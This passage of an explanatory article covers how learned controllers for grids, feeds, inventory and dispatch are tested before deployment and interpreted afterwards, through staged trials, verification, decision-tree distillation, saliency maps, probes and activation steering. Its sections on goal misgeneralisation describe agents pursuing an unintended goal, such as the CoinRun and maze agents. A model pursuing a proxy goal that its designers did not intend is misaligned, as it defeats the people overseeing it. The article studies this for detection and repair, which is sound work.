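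The evidence that bridging reduces polarisation is less clear. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, two rankings each had a statistically significant effect. One raised compassionate and curious posts while lowering insults and outrage, and the other added news from a balanced set of sources. Neither raising the constructive posts alone nor replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value had a significant effect. But all the estimates were in the same direction, and the experiment could not reliably distinguish the rankings' effects.

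### User controls

Users can also correct a feed themselves, but few do. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts. Defaults matter much more. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

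The few people who do respond provide useful information. When Facebook used dismissals and similar feedback to predict which posts people would dislike, viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent and more people said posts were worth their time. Organised groups can abuse such signals by reporting their opponents, so some platforms limit how much any one person's feedback counts. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a more detailed form of control, a system by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to let people rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. It would still depend on people choosing to use it.

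### Outside audits

Auditors have two main ways to see a feed without the platform's cooperation. They can create test accounts that differ in one respect, such as which videos they watch, and compare what the system recommends. This isolates the effect of that difference, but a test account lacks a real person's friends and years of history. Or real users can donate copies of their feeds, as the participants in Milli's study did. Donated feeds are more realistic, but many people are reluctant to install the software that collects them. Gauthier and colleagues offered extra payment for running an extension once on a desktop computer, and only about one in eight participants did so.

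Audits can reveal faults that don't show up in the platform's own totals, such as the low ratings for political tweets. They improve a feed only if the platform chooses to act on them or the law requires it to. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* reported in August 2026 that X also had a new tool that could show individual users whether its systems had limited the reach of their posts.

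### Emergency changes to ranking

In a crisis, a platform can change its weights for everyone at once. Facebook did this around the November 2020 US election with temporary measures that staff called "break glass". In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimated that misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter while the measures were in force.

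During that election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no effect on polarisation. For part of that time, Facebook's emergency measures had changed the standard feed used for comparison, so the result may not apply to the ordinary algorithm.

An engineer can change a ranking weight quickly, but knowing when a change is needed is much harder. In July 2026, X corrected a fault that may have filled people's main feeds with posts from accounts they did not follow, and MediaPost's *X* (2026) described the fault as a possible factor in the app's volatility. A comparable fault on a power grid would trip a line, but on a social network it can look like people being unpleasant to each other, so engineers have little reason to suspect the software. Correcting the ranking may not undo the effects, since the people in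 Gauthier's study kept following the accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them.

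## How can a controller be tested before it is put in charge?

A platform can reverse a bad ranking change after release, but a grid controller's first serious mistake may cause a blackout. Engineers therefore test a controller in stages, giving it more influence over real equipment at each one. They can't ask it what it would do in a storm, so they have to simulate a storm, use records of a past one, or wait for a real one.

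| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller runs a simulated system while a program adds faults, odd demand or attacks | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Historical replay | The controller makes decisions against recorded demand, weather or prices | Reactions to its actions, and events absent from the records |
| Shadow running | The controller receives live measurements, but engineers only record its proposals | The consequences of its own actions |
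| Limited trial | The controller runs a few products, one district or certain hours | Rare failures, slow effects, and effects that appear only at full scale |
| Wider release | The controller runs most or all of the system | The effect of the controller itself, once no comparison group remains |

A simulated opponent tests a controller only against the attacks its rules allow. The grid controller that avoided attacks by keeping lines out of service faced an opponent that followed a fixed protocol. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest, as a next step, opponents that adapt their timing and targets to cause as much disruption as possible.

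Their controller's code also ran differently in the team's own tests than on the contest platform. The controller uses a table of factors that estimate how power flows shift when the grid changes. In the tests, the code updated the table whenever the grid's layout changed. On the platform, it kept using the factors for the initial layout, because it read them from a copy of the grid that the platform never advanced.

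Shadow running can expose such faults because the code runs on the operator's own systems, with real sensors, gaps in the data and time limits. But it tests only one decision at a time. Suppose the controller proposes splitting a substation at nine o'clock and the control room does something else. At five past nine, the controller's data reflect the control room's action, not its own proposal. Months of sensible proposals therefore don't show that a whole day under its control would have gone well.

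### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a controller completes 208 simulated weeks without a failure. The final AI4RealNet test had that many scenarios. If the true chance of failure is $p$ per week, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{208}$. The highest failure rate that the record still allows at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{208} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/208} \approx 0.014$$

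That is about 1.4 per cent a week. At this rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

$$1 - (1-p)^{52} = 1 - 0.05^{52/208} \approx 0.53$$

Four years of simulated weeks without a failure are compatible with a 53 per cent chance of failure in the next year. This is an upper limit, and the true chance may be far lower. As a rule of thumb, $n$ clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about $3/n$ per trial. To show that failures happen no more than once in ten years, engineers would need about 1,560 clean weeks, or 30 years, which only a simulator can supply.

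Krame Kadurha's controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks, so it failed in about 9 per cent. The benchmark includes frequent attacks, so this rate does not predict how often the controller would fail on a real grid.

The calculation assumes that the weeks are independent and come from the same range of conditions that the controller will meet in use. Suppose the 208 scenarios were 26 weeks of weather, each run with eight different schedules of faults. If failures depended only on the weather, there would be only 26 independent tests, and the limit would rise from 1.4 to 11 per cent a week. An error in the simulator is worse, because it affects every week and running more weeks will not reveal it.

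Test results are also weaker evidence if engineers used the same scenarios to choose between versions of the controller. Krame Kadurha's team ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on one set of 208 scenarios, and the contest used a separate set for the final test. The submitted version completed 184 weeks in the first set and 189 in the second, but its average score fell from 72.9 to 64.4, and the team has not found out why. Small samples can mislead too. One alternative setting scored 16.5 points higher on ten scenarios, but adopting it raised the score on the full validation set by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance.

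### Passing the tests for the wrong reason

More tests do not help if they repeat a coincidence that was present in training. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents could still dodge the enemies, but they often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

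This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a different goal from the one its designers intended. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was correct. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not distinguish between the two goals. Testing the policy on more levels of the same kind, however many, would not have revealed the problem.

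Even the moved-coin test can make an agent seem to pursue the coin when it does not. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco's team did find fewer misses than they would expect from an agent that ignored the coin, so the coin probably had some influence.

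A little variety in training made a large difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. But it is hard to know what to vary. If overloads always come with high evening demand in training, a grid controller might learn to respond to the demand rather than to the overloads. It would then pass 208 weeks of similar tests but do nothing when solar power overloads a line on a sunny spring afternoon with low demand.

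### Proofs about congestion control

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, so it doesn't depend on picking the right examples. Researchers have tried it on Aurora, a learned congestion-control program that uses recent statistics such as delay and throughput to choose a sending rate. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced Aurora, reported good performance on networks very different from those in training, but named safety, fairness and generalisation as remaining problems. The training conditions were narrow, with one sender, one receiver, one link and mostly little congestion, according to *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024).

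A verification tool called whiRL searches for counterexamples. Engineers specify a range of measurements, such as high delay and heavy packet loss, and a behaviour that must not occur. A solver then looks for a sequence of measurements in that range that leads the controller to that behaviour. If it finds one, engineers can study the failure. If it proves that none exists, the behaviour cannot occur anywhere in the range, including at values that no simulation tried.

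Some of the properties concern *liveness*, meaning that something desirable must eventually happen. When a link stays congested, for example, the controller should eventually reduce its rate. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presented whiRL 2.0 and proved two liveness properties of Aurora that the first version could not verify. The proofs hold for runs of any length and use k-induction, which shows first that nothing goes wrong in the first $k$ steps, and then that any $k$ good steps in a row must lead to another good step.

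These guarantees are fairly weak. A controller that eventually slows down may still slow down too late. The same paper also looked for conditions in which Aurora fails to reduce its rate at the next step when the network is congested. A proof about one sender's rate also doesn't show that the sender shares the link fairly with others.

Size is the main obstacle. Aurora's network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons, and each is either active or inactive for a given input, which allows up to $2^{48}$ combinations, or about 280 trillion. A solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but in the worst case each extra neuron doubles the work. Checking $k$ steps also requires $k$ linked copies of the network. A grid policy can have thousands of inputs and far more neurons, and a proof about its effects would also have to include the physics of power flow between steps.

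*Canopy* (2024) uses verification during training instead of leaving it to the end, because controllers trained only for good performance can break important requirements in the worst case. It passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output for those inputs. If part of the output range breaks a requirement, training penalises the network. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, so a failed check does not always mean a real fault.

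Training a controller against a correct certificate is less risky than training it against an anomaly detector, because the certificate rules out every violation of the property within its stated range, while a detector can miss some problems. The controller may still be dangerous in ways that engineers left out of the property or the range.

### Replaying past demand

Stock ordering is well suited to historical replay, because the amount a shop orders hardly changes what its customers want. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) used replay to train and test a learned ordering policy at Amazon. Their simulator replays recorded demand, prices and costs, and recalculates stock and sales as if the new policy had placed the orders. This assumes that the orders don't affect any of the recorded quantities. The same assumption would not hold for a recommender, because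 its users react to what it shows them.

The records have to be corrected for times when a product was out of stock, because sales fall to zero although people still want it. Madeka's team estimated the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. Suppose 1,000 visits while a product was available led to 40 sales, and the page had another 500 visits after the product ran out. At the same rate, those 500 visits would have led to 20 more sales, so the simulator records a demand of 60.

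The team also proved an upper bound on the error of such a back-test. If the products' histories are independent, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of products, so four times as many products halve it. But the histories aren't fully independent, because a recession or a heatwave affects thousands of products together. The problem is even clearer when products share a resource such as warehouse space. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* that Amazon has many product histories but only one history of its warehouse capacity limits. They therefore tested their system on artificial sequences of limits that resembled the real one.

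In the back-test, the best learned policy earned 23 per cent more than a standard ordering rule, according to the paper's text. Its table of results implies 21 per cent. A live trial then randomly assigned 10,000 products to the learned policy or the existing system for 26 weeks. The learned policy held about 12 per cent less stock, with no detectable change in revenue.

Madeka and colleagues acknowledged that their simulator assumed suppliers always delivered the full order. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues added a model of orders that arrive in several shipments or only in part. They compared policies trained with the old and new simulators by back-testing both in the new one. "Reward" here is sales revenue minus the cost of stock bought, and the changes are relative to conventional ordering rules.

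| Deliveries in the training simulator | Reward in back-test | Reward in live trials | Stock held in live trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order arrives complete | +9.6% | No detectable change | −15.2% |
| Orders may be split or incomplete | +17.8% | +3.5%, then +2.7% | +11.1%, then +3.3% |

Madeka's team had already reported the live trial in the first row, with a somewhat different estimate for stock. Correcting the simulator seems to have helped, but the live gains were at most a fifth of the gain in the back-test. This comparison is rough because the periods and products differed. The back-test also favoured the second policy because it used the simulator that policy had trained in. Back-tests of this kind are more useful for choosing which policy to try next than for predicting how much it will earn.

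Live trials also let the team check the simulator. A policy that places unusual orders might get unusual deliveries, which would make the delivery forecasts wrong for the very policy being tested. In the third trial, the forecasts were generally about as accurate for the learned policy's orders as for the old system's.

### A release in steps at Alibaba

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese retailer Alibaba moved a learned policy from a pilot to full control in about 15 months. In July 2024, the policy took over 10 per cent of imported products, which the company chose because their stock was badly managed. Compared with the other imported products, the average time goods stayed in stock fell by 9.53 days, and shortages fell slightly too.

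In April 2025, the policy took over all imported products and 87 per cent of domestic ones. The reduction was now only one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in shortages. A pilot on problem products has more room for improvement, and some of those products would probably have recovered anyway. The rollout left too few products on the old system for a fair comparison, so Alibaba simulated what the old system would have done.

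By October 2025, the policy controlled every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks. Each retraining produces a new policy, so a trial of the old policy is only indirect evidence about the new one. The company checked stock levels over two months that included retraining, and found that imported products spent 20 per cent less time in stock than a year earlier. That suggests nothing went badly wrong, but other things may also have changed over the year.

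### Trials of ride dispatch

Randomly assigning products works because one product's orders seldom affect another's. But ride-hailing passengers share drivers. If a new dispatch program gives a nearby driver to one passenger, another passenger under the old program may wait longer, and the new program will look better than it is. Companies therefore use *switchback* trials, in which a whole city alternates between the two programs, perhaps every few hours.

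Switching can also cause carryover, where one program's effects persist into the next program's turn. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the example of drivers whose positions still reflect an earlier rule when the next one begins. If the new program leaves drivers in better places, the old one benefits after each switch and the trial understates the improvement. To avoid this, the paper uses only outcomes that follow a long enough period under one program. Companies can also switch less often. If positions take half an hour to settle, carryover affects half of every one-hour block but only an eighth of every four-hour block. However, two weeks contain 336 one-hour blocks and only 84 four-hour ones, so results from the longer blocks are more exposed to chance. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) uses a ride-hailing company's past experiments to choose between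 such schedules.

The effects are also small. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) puts the usual gain from a new dispatch policy at 0.5 to 2 per cent, while trials typically last a few weeks. Suppose completed rides per hour have a standard deviation of 10 per cent after allowing for the time of day. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent gain, a trial would need about 1,570 hours under each program, or 19 weeks in total in a single city. Running the trial in many cities at once shortens this.

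Lyft ran its switchback trial in all its cities. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) describes a program that continually learns how valuable it is to have a driver at each place and time, and uses these estimates to match drivers with passengers. The share of requests for which no driver was found fell by 13 per cent, and the share that passengers cancelled fell by 3 per cent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. A switchback trial can't show whether drivers would gradually leave or change their hours under the new program, because all of them work under both the old program and the new one.

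### Does the controller need to learn?

A learned controller is harder to inspect than hand-written rules, so it should at least perform better in the same tests, but on power grids it often doesn't. Krame Kadurha's team tried learned components in three parts of their controller. One proposed extra actions, but any improvement was too small to detect. Another ranked the candidate actions and at best equalled the hand-written ranking. The third chose actions directly and performed worse after training than before. The team limits these findings to the models, inputs and training labels it tested.

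In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026), Zetto, Schäfer and Huang report much stronger results. They adapted the method behind AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. On a grid with 14 substations, their controller survived an average of 98.43 per cent of each four-week scenario, compared with 91.80 per cent for a well-tuned learned policy without search and 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. The results for both learned controllers come from the best point in each training run, which makes them look better. The figures also measure time survived, not the share of scenarios completed, so they don't give a failure rate.

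The search may account for most of the controller's performance. When Zetto and colleagues removed the learned guidance, the controller still survived 7,220 of 8,064 steps, compared with 7,250 with the guidance, and needed less training. They ask whether researchers should improve the search and its physical rules before trying to learn more complex policies.

In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) compare their learned controller with others on a 118-substation grid. It survived an average of 435 steps of a 2,017-step week, compared with 113 for a standard learned policy and 718 for an agent engineered for that grid. Their controller could make only one change at a time where the rules allowed several, which explains part of its gap with the engineered agent. They used only five test weeks for each grid. On the smallest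 grid, their controller completed all five, but by the earlier calculation its failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent a week.

On a grid with 36 substations, the learned controller took under a millisecond per step, compared with 184 milliseconds for a program that simulated every available action, and earned about 95 per cent as much reward. The time saved hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart. Krame Kadurha's controller, which simulates its options on the larger grid, makes 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds. Speed would matter more on much larger grids or in congestion control.

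The case for learning is stronger in stock ordering, where learned policies have beaten established systems in live trials. Even there, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that earlier learning methods matched good conventional rules only after extensive tuning, and often lost to specialised ones. In Madeka's back-test, a simple adjustment to the standard rule came within 7 per cent of the best learned policy. Alibaba's policy keeps part of a conventional rule. Its network sets a target stock level, and the stock already held or on its way is then subtracted. A planner can therefore compare the target with expected sales, even though the network's output includes no explanation.

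## What can be learned by looking inside the controller?

Tests show what a controller does in situations that engineers thought to try. Knowing which measurements it responds to would give them a better idea of what to try next. A learned policy is unusually easy to study this way because engineers can read every number in its network, rerun it on altered inputs and change its internal values while it runs. It is harder to turn millions of numbers into an explanation that a person can use, and to check that the explanation is true.

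### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is line 12 above 95 per cent of its limit?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action. In distillation, engineers train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used distillation method designed to produce policies that a program can check.

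VIPER first runs the network on its task and records each state with the action the network chose. It trains a decision tree on these examples and then puts the tree in control. The tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely have reached. VIPER looks up what the network would do in those states, adds the answers to its examples and trains a new tree on all of them. After many rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the best tree.

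Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER draws each state $s$ from its collection with a probability proportional to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected total reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total if action $a$ is forced first and the network then resumes control. Suppose that on a calm grid the network's choice leads to a total of 100 and the worst action leads to 98. The weight is the difference, 2. On an overloaded grid, the totals might be 90 and 10, giving a weight of 80, so that state appears 40 times as often as the calm one in the tree's training data.

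The Pong tree had 769 nodes (questions and final actions) and matched the network's perfect score. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took three nodes, but a simulated running robot took 9,757 and lost about 4 per cent of the reward. The Pong tree's task was also easier than the network's, because the tree received seven numbers about the ball and paddle instead of the screen image.

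A person can trace one decision through a 769-node tree but can't keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore calls VIPER's trees explainable but says the deep ones are not interpretable. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

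### Why a faithful tree can miss the danger

The usual measure of a distilled tree is its *fidelity*, which in its simplest form is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network agree. A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If the grid is in serious danger during 100 of them, a tree could differ from the network on all 100 and still have a fidelity of 99.9 per cent.

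Bastani's team proved that the problem can be even worse, because ranking imitators by fidelity can pick one that earns nothing. In their example, the network walks an agent left along a corridor to a door near the end, then through it to a large reward. An imitator that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, where it walks past and earns nothing. Another that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

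VIPER's weights are meant to prevent this, but they depend on the network's own estimates of reward. If the network was never trained on winter storms and wrongly rates every action in a storm as harmless, VIPER will give those states little weight too.

The tree can also have faults that the network lacks. On a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so an engineer who treated the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly reported a fault in the network. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top and used the solver to prove that the new version never loses. They could not say whether the network had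 other faults.

### Trees for video and network traffic

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the quality of each few-second segment of an online video. The paper's system, Metis, also prunes branches that contribute little. Pruning Pensieve's tree from as many as 1,000 final branches to 200 lowered the viewing-quality score, which is based on what the viewer experiences, by less than 0.6 per cent.

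The first decisions in the tree depended on the quality of the previous piece of video, which other methods gave less prominence. This gave the team the idea of feeding that input directly into the network's last layer. When they rebuilt and retrained the network this way, viewing quality rose by 5.1 per cent on average.

They also found that Pensieve, which can choose among six quality levels, hardly ever used two of the middle ones. On a steady connection where the second-highest level was always the best choice, Pensieve picked it 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise jumped between the levels above and below. Training had probably reinforced four levels that worked fairly well until the policy abandoned the other two. The team made those two levels more common in the tree's training examples, and the resulting tree beat the original network by about 1 per cent on average.

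A simple count of Pensieve's choices was enough to reveal this fault, and other researchers had already reported it. The tree was more useful for the repair, because converting the network took less than 40 seconds, while retraining it could have taken days. However, Metis's trees cannot faithfully copy networks with internal memory, whose decisions depend on more than the current inputs.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (*AI/ML for Network Security*, 2022) built a related tool called Trustee to look for models that succeed for the wrong reason. It trains many trees on different samples of the data and keeps the tree from each batch that best matches the model. It then prunes these trees to the few branches that handle the most cases and reports the one that agrees best with the others. This makes one odd sample less likely to produce a misleading explanation. Most of the models they examined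 classify traffic rather than control anything, but a controller trained on recorded data can pick up the same kinds of shortcut.

One model was supposed to recognise traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's connection, from the first 784 bytes of each recording. Trustee produced a decision tree with just three checks, each on one byte, that reproduced every decision the model made on the test data. The bytes had nothing to do with encryption. All the ordinary recordings began with a header that about 90 per cent of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different kinds of information in the two groups.

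The researchers then altered those three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. If the model had followed the tree's logic, it would have misclassified every recording. Its accuracy did not change, because it could use other shortcuts. Its performance dropped to about chance only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The tree had perfect fidelity and had correctly identified a flaw in the data, but it was wrong about what the model needed. When several clues always occur together, a tree can match every decision the network makes while relying on a different clue.

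Another model detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. Trustee showed that the model relied on features such as the size of the server's replies, and the researchers noticed that the recorded attacks all left their connections open. They generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection, and the model missed all of them. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Trustee by repeatedly removing features that would not be valid in use, which improved traffic classifiers' performance in new settings by up to three times.

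On a grid, a tree that split on the month near the top would be a good reason to test the controller on January's loadings with July's date. The controller could still be using the date as a shortcut even if the tree never split on the month.

### Which inputs, which rewards and which moments?

Attribution methods score each input by its influence on a decision. For policies that take images as input, the scores form a *saliency map*, in which brighter areas have more influence. One common method blurs each small patch of the image in turn and measures how much the policy's output changes. For a grid controller, the same method would replace each line's reading in turn with that line's average, then rank the lines by how much the output changes.

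People often explain why an area of a saliency map is bright without testing the explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

The researchers tested three such explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and many people believed that trained agents learn to aim at gaps in the wall. The map was bright around a gap. But when the researchers moved the whole wall sideways, the brightness around the gap changed depending on its new position, so the map had not shown a general habit of aiming at gaps.

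In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues overwrote the score in four ways. The agent did worse by different amounts, often because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. They also tested the impression that enemies get brighter on the map as they approach the player, and found almost no relationship between brightness and distance. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them.

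A stronger kind of attribution makes predictions that engineers can check. For RouteNet, a learned system that chooses routes through a computer network, Metis searches for the links that matter most to the chosen paths. It gives every pairing of a path and a link a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the weights $W$ to minimise

$$D(Y_W, Y) + \lambda_1 \lVert W \rVert + \lambda_2 H(W)$$

The first term measures how much the routing changes when the weights scale down parts of the input. The second favours marking only a few links as important, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. In one case, the first link of a path from node 6 to node 9 received a weight of 0.886. The researchers interpreted this as a result of the path being shorter than its alternatives.

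They also tested whether an engineer could use the weights to choose the faster of two detours when traffic has to leave its usual path. The team predicted that the faster detour would be the one that left the path at the link with the lower weight. This prediction was right in 72 per cent of 750 comparisons and close in another 19 per cent.

*Reward decomposition* explains a choice by its expected results. Engineers train a separate estimate for each term of the reward function, so that $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$, where $c$ stands for a term such as cost. A grid controller might produce these figures when a line is close to its limit:

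| Possible action | Keeping supply on | Spare line capacity | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a substation | 40 | 6 | −1 | 45 |
| Redispatch | 41 | 9 | −8 | 42 |

The controller splits the substation because redispatch would lose 7 more points on cost and gain only 4 on security. An operator who disagrees can see that the weight on cost is what to dispute. However, the table contains only what the designers put in the reward. If they left out surviving the loss of another line, the explanation will omit it too. The estimates may also be wrong.

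Nobody can watch a whole week of control, so a program called HIGHLIGHTS summarizes it by picking out short clips of the moments that matter most, usually those where the gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions is largest. For a grid, it might show an engineer ten of the week's 2,016 five-minute decisions. The reward gap is nearly the same quantity as VIPER's weight and has the same weakness. A summary will leave out a dangerous moment if the controller rates it as harmless.

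### Reading and changing a network's internal values

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a particular fact from them. To build one for a grid controller, engineers could record the activations at thousands of steps, note whether a given power line became overloaded in the hour after each one, and fit a simple formula that predicts this from the activations alone. If the formula predicts well on new data, the information is present in the network.

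A network's activations can carry information that has no effect on its actions. To test whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers keep the input the same, change only the activations that seem to represent that information, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, so the agent sometimes went there when the cheese was elsewhere, an example of goal misgeneralisation. A layer about halfway through the network had 128 grids of 256 activations each. In 11 of these grids, the high values tracked the cheese's position.

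The researchers then copied the activations of those 11 grids from a run on one maze into a run on another. If the grids represent the cheese's position, this should change the agent's route when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes, but not when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, copying changed the agent's most likely move at a fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese's position differed and in 11 per cent when it was the same. The difference is good evidence that the grids influence behaviour mainly through the cheese's position. The changes in the 11 per cent of cases suggest that the grids also carry some other information.

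The team could also steer the agent. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. This control was partial and worked best for places near the agent's usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in ways the team had not found.

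In another experiment, the team subtracted the pattern of activations that the cheese normally causes, and the agent became much less likely to seek the cheese. Adding the pattern instead had no effect. So an engineer who found a similar pattern for caution in a grid controller couldn't assume that strengthening it would make the controller more careful.

For a grid, engineers could do the equivalent of the copying test by inserting activations from a run where one line is overloaded into a run where it isn't. If the controller then acts to relieve that line, those activations probably influence its decision. Engineers would need to repeat the test with activations from a run with the same line loading but a different hour and weather, to check that nothing else caused the change.

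Probes can also reveal what a controller plans to do. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with no built-in planning program. The researchers used probes to find plans in the agent's activations, watched the plans form, and then changed them to confirm that they affected what the agent did. The agent's planning seemed similar to searching forwards and backwards through the puzzle at the same time. It began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra time to compute.

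If grid controllers also form plans, a probe could show an operator which switching actions a controller is planning before it takes any of them. These plans might be harder to check than plans in Sokoban, where the boxes and targets are on the screen. A grid controller's plan might depend on forecasts of demand and weather, and it could change as soon as the forecasts do.

### Sparse autoencoders

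Researchers who build a probe must already know what they are looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that searches for recurring patterns without being given a list. It turns the activations $h$ into a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

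where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version. The first part penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents.

Suppose that one feature in a recommender is most active for people who have just watched several diet videos. Engineers could test whether it promotes diet videos by setting it to zero, ranking the same videos again, and checking whether fewer diet videos appear near the top. The maze experiments used the same kind of test. In a grid controller, engineers could compare each feature with recorded line loadings, weather and switch positions without first describing the feature in words.

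Most experience with sparse autoencoders comes from language models, where people can read the text that activates a feature. The method should transfer most easily to recommenders adapted from language models, such as X's. With any controller, training minimises the autoencoder's average error, so the features may describe ordinary operation very well but leave out a rare pattern, such as one that appears only before a blackout.

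### Do explanations help anyone fix a fault?

An accurate explanation may not help someone repair the controller. Some of the most encouraging evidence that explanations can help comes from a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues, which *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes in its review of earlier work. The agent played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship's position. Non-experts looked at altered game scenes that would have made the agent choose a different action, and the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent.

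That is a large improvement, but it concerns one planted flaw in a simple game, and a flaw still has to be repaired after it is identified. The evidence on letting people ask follow-up questions is mixed. In one study, an interactive tool helped people recognise faulty behaviour. In another study of the same tool, people who watched a fixed set of clips made more correct guesses at first than the tool's users, who gained an advantage only after checking their guesses repeatedly.

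Rachum and colleagues propose a more direct test called EvalXRL. They would deliberately break a controller, give it to an AI coding agent along with one explanation method, and measure how well the controller works after the agent has tried to repair it. The repair score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P$ is the controller's performance. If the broken version scores 40, the healthy one 90 and the repaired one 75, the repair score is 0.7. Coding agents can often find faults without help, so the test subtracts the score of an agent that had no explanation method. If that agent reached 0.6, the method gets credit for only 0.1. A third agent would receive a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair.

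The planned tests include simplified versions of data-centre cooling and traffic lights. One cooling controller learned from summer weather but has to work in winter. Another receives temperature readings that are 5°C too high. A third saves energy in the short term by repeatedly changing its settings, but breaks limits that apply over several steps. A faulty traffic controller switches its lights back and forth, which increases the number of cars passing each second but makes the queues longer.

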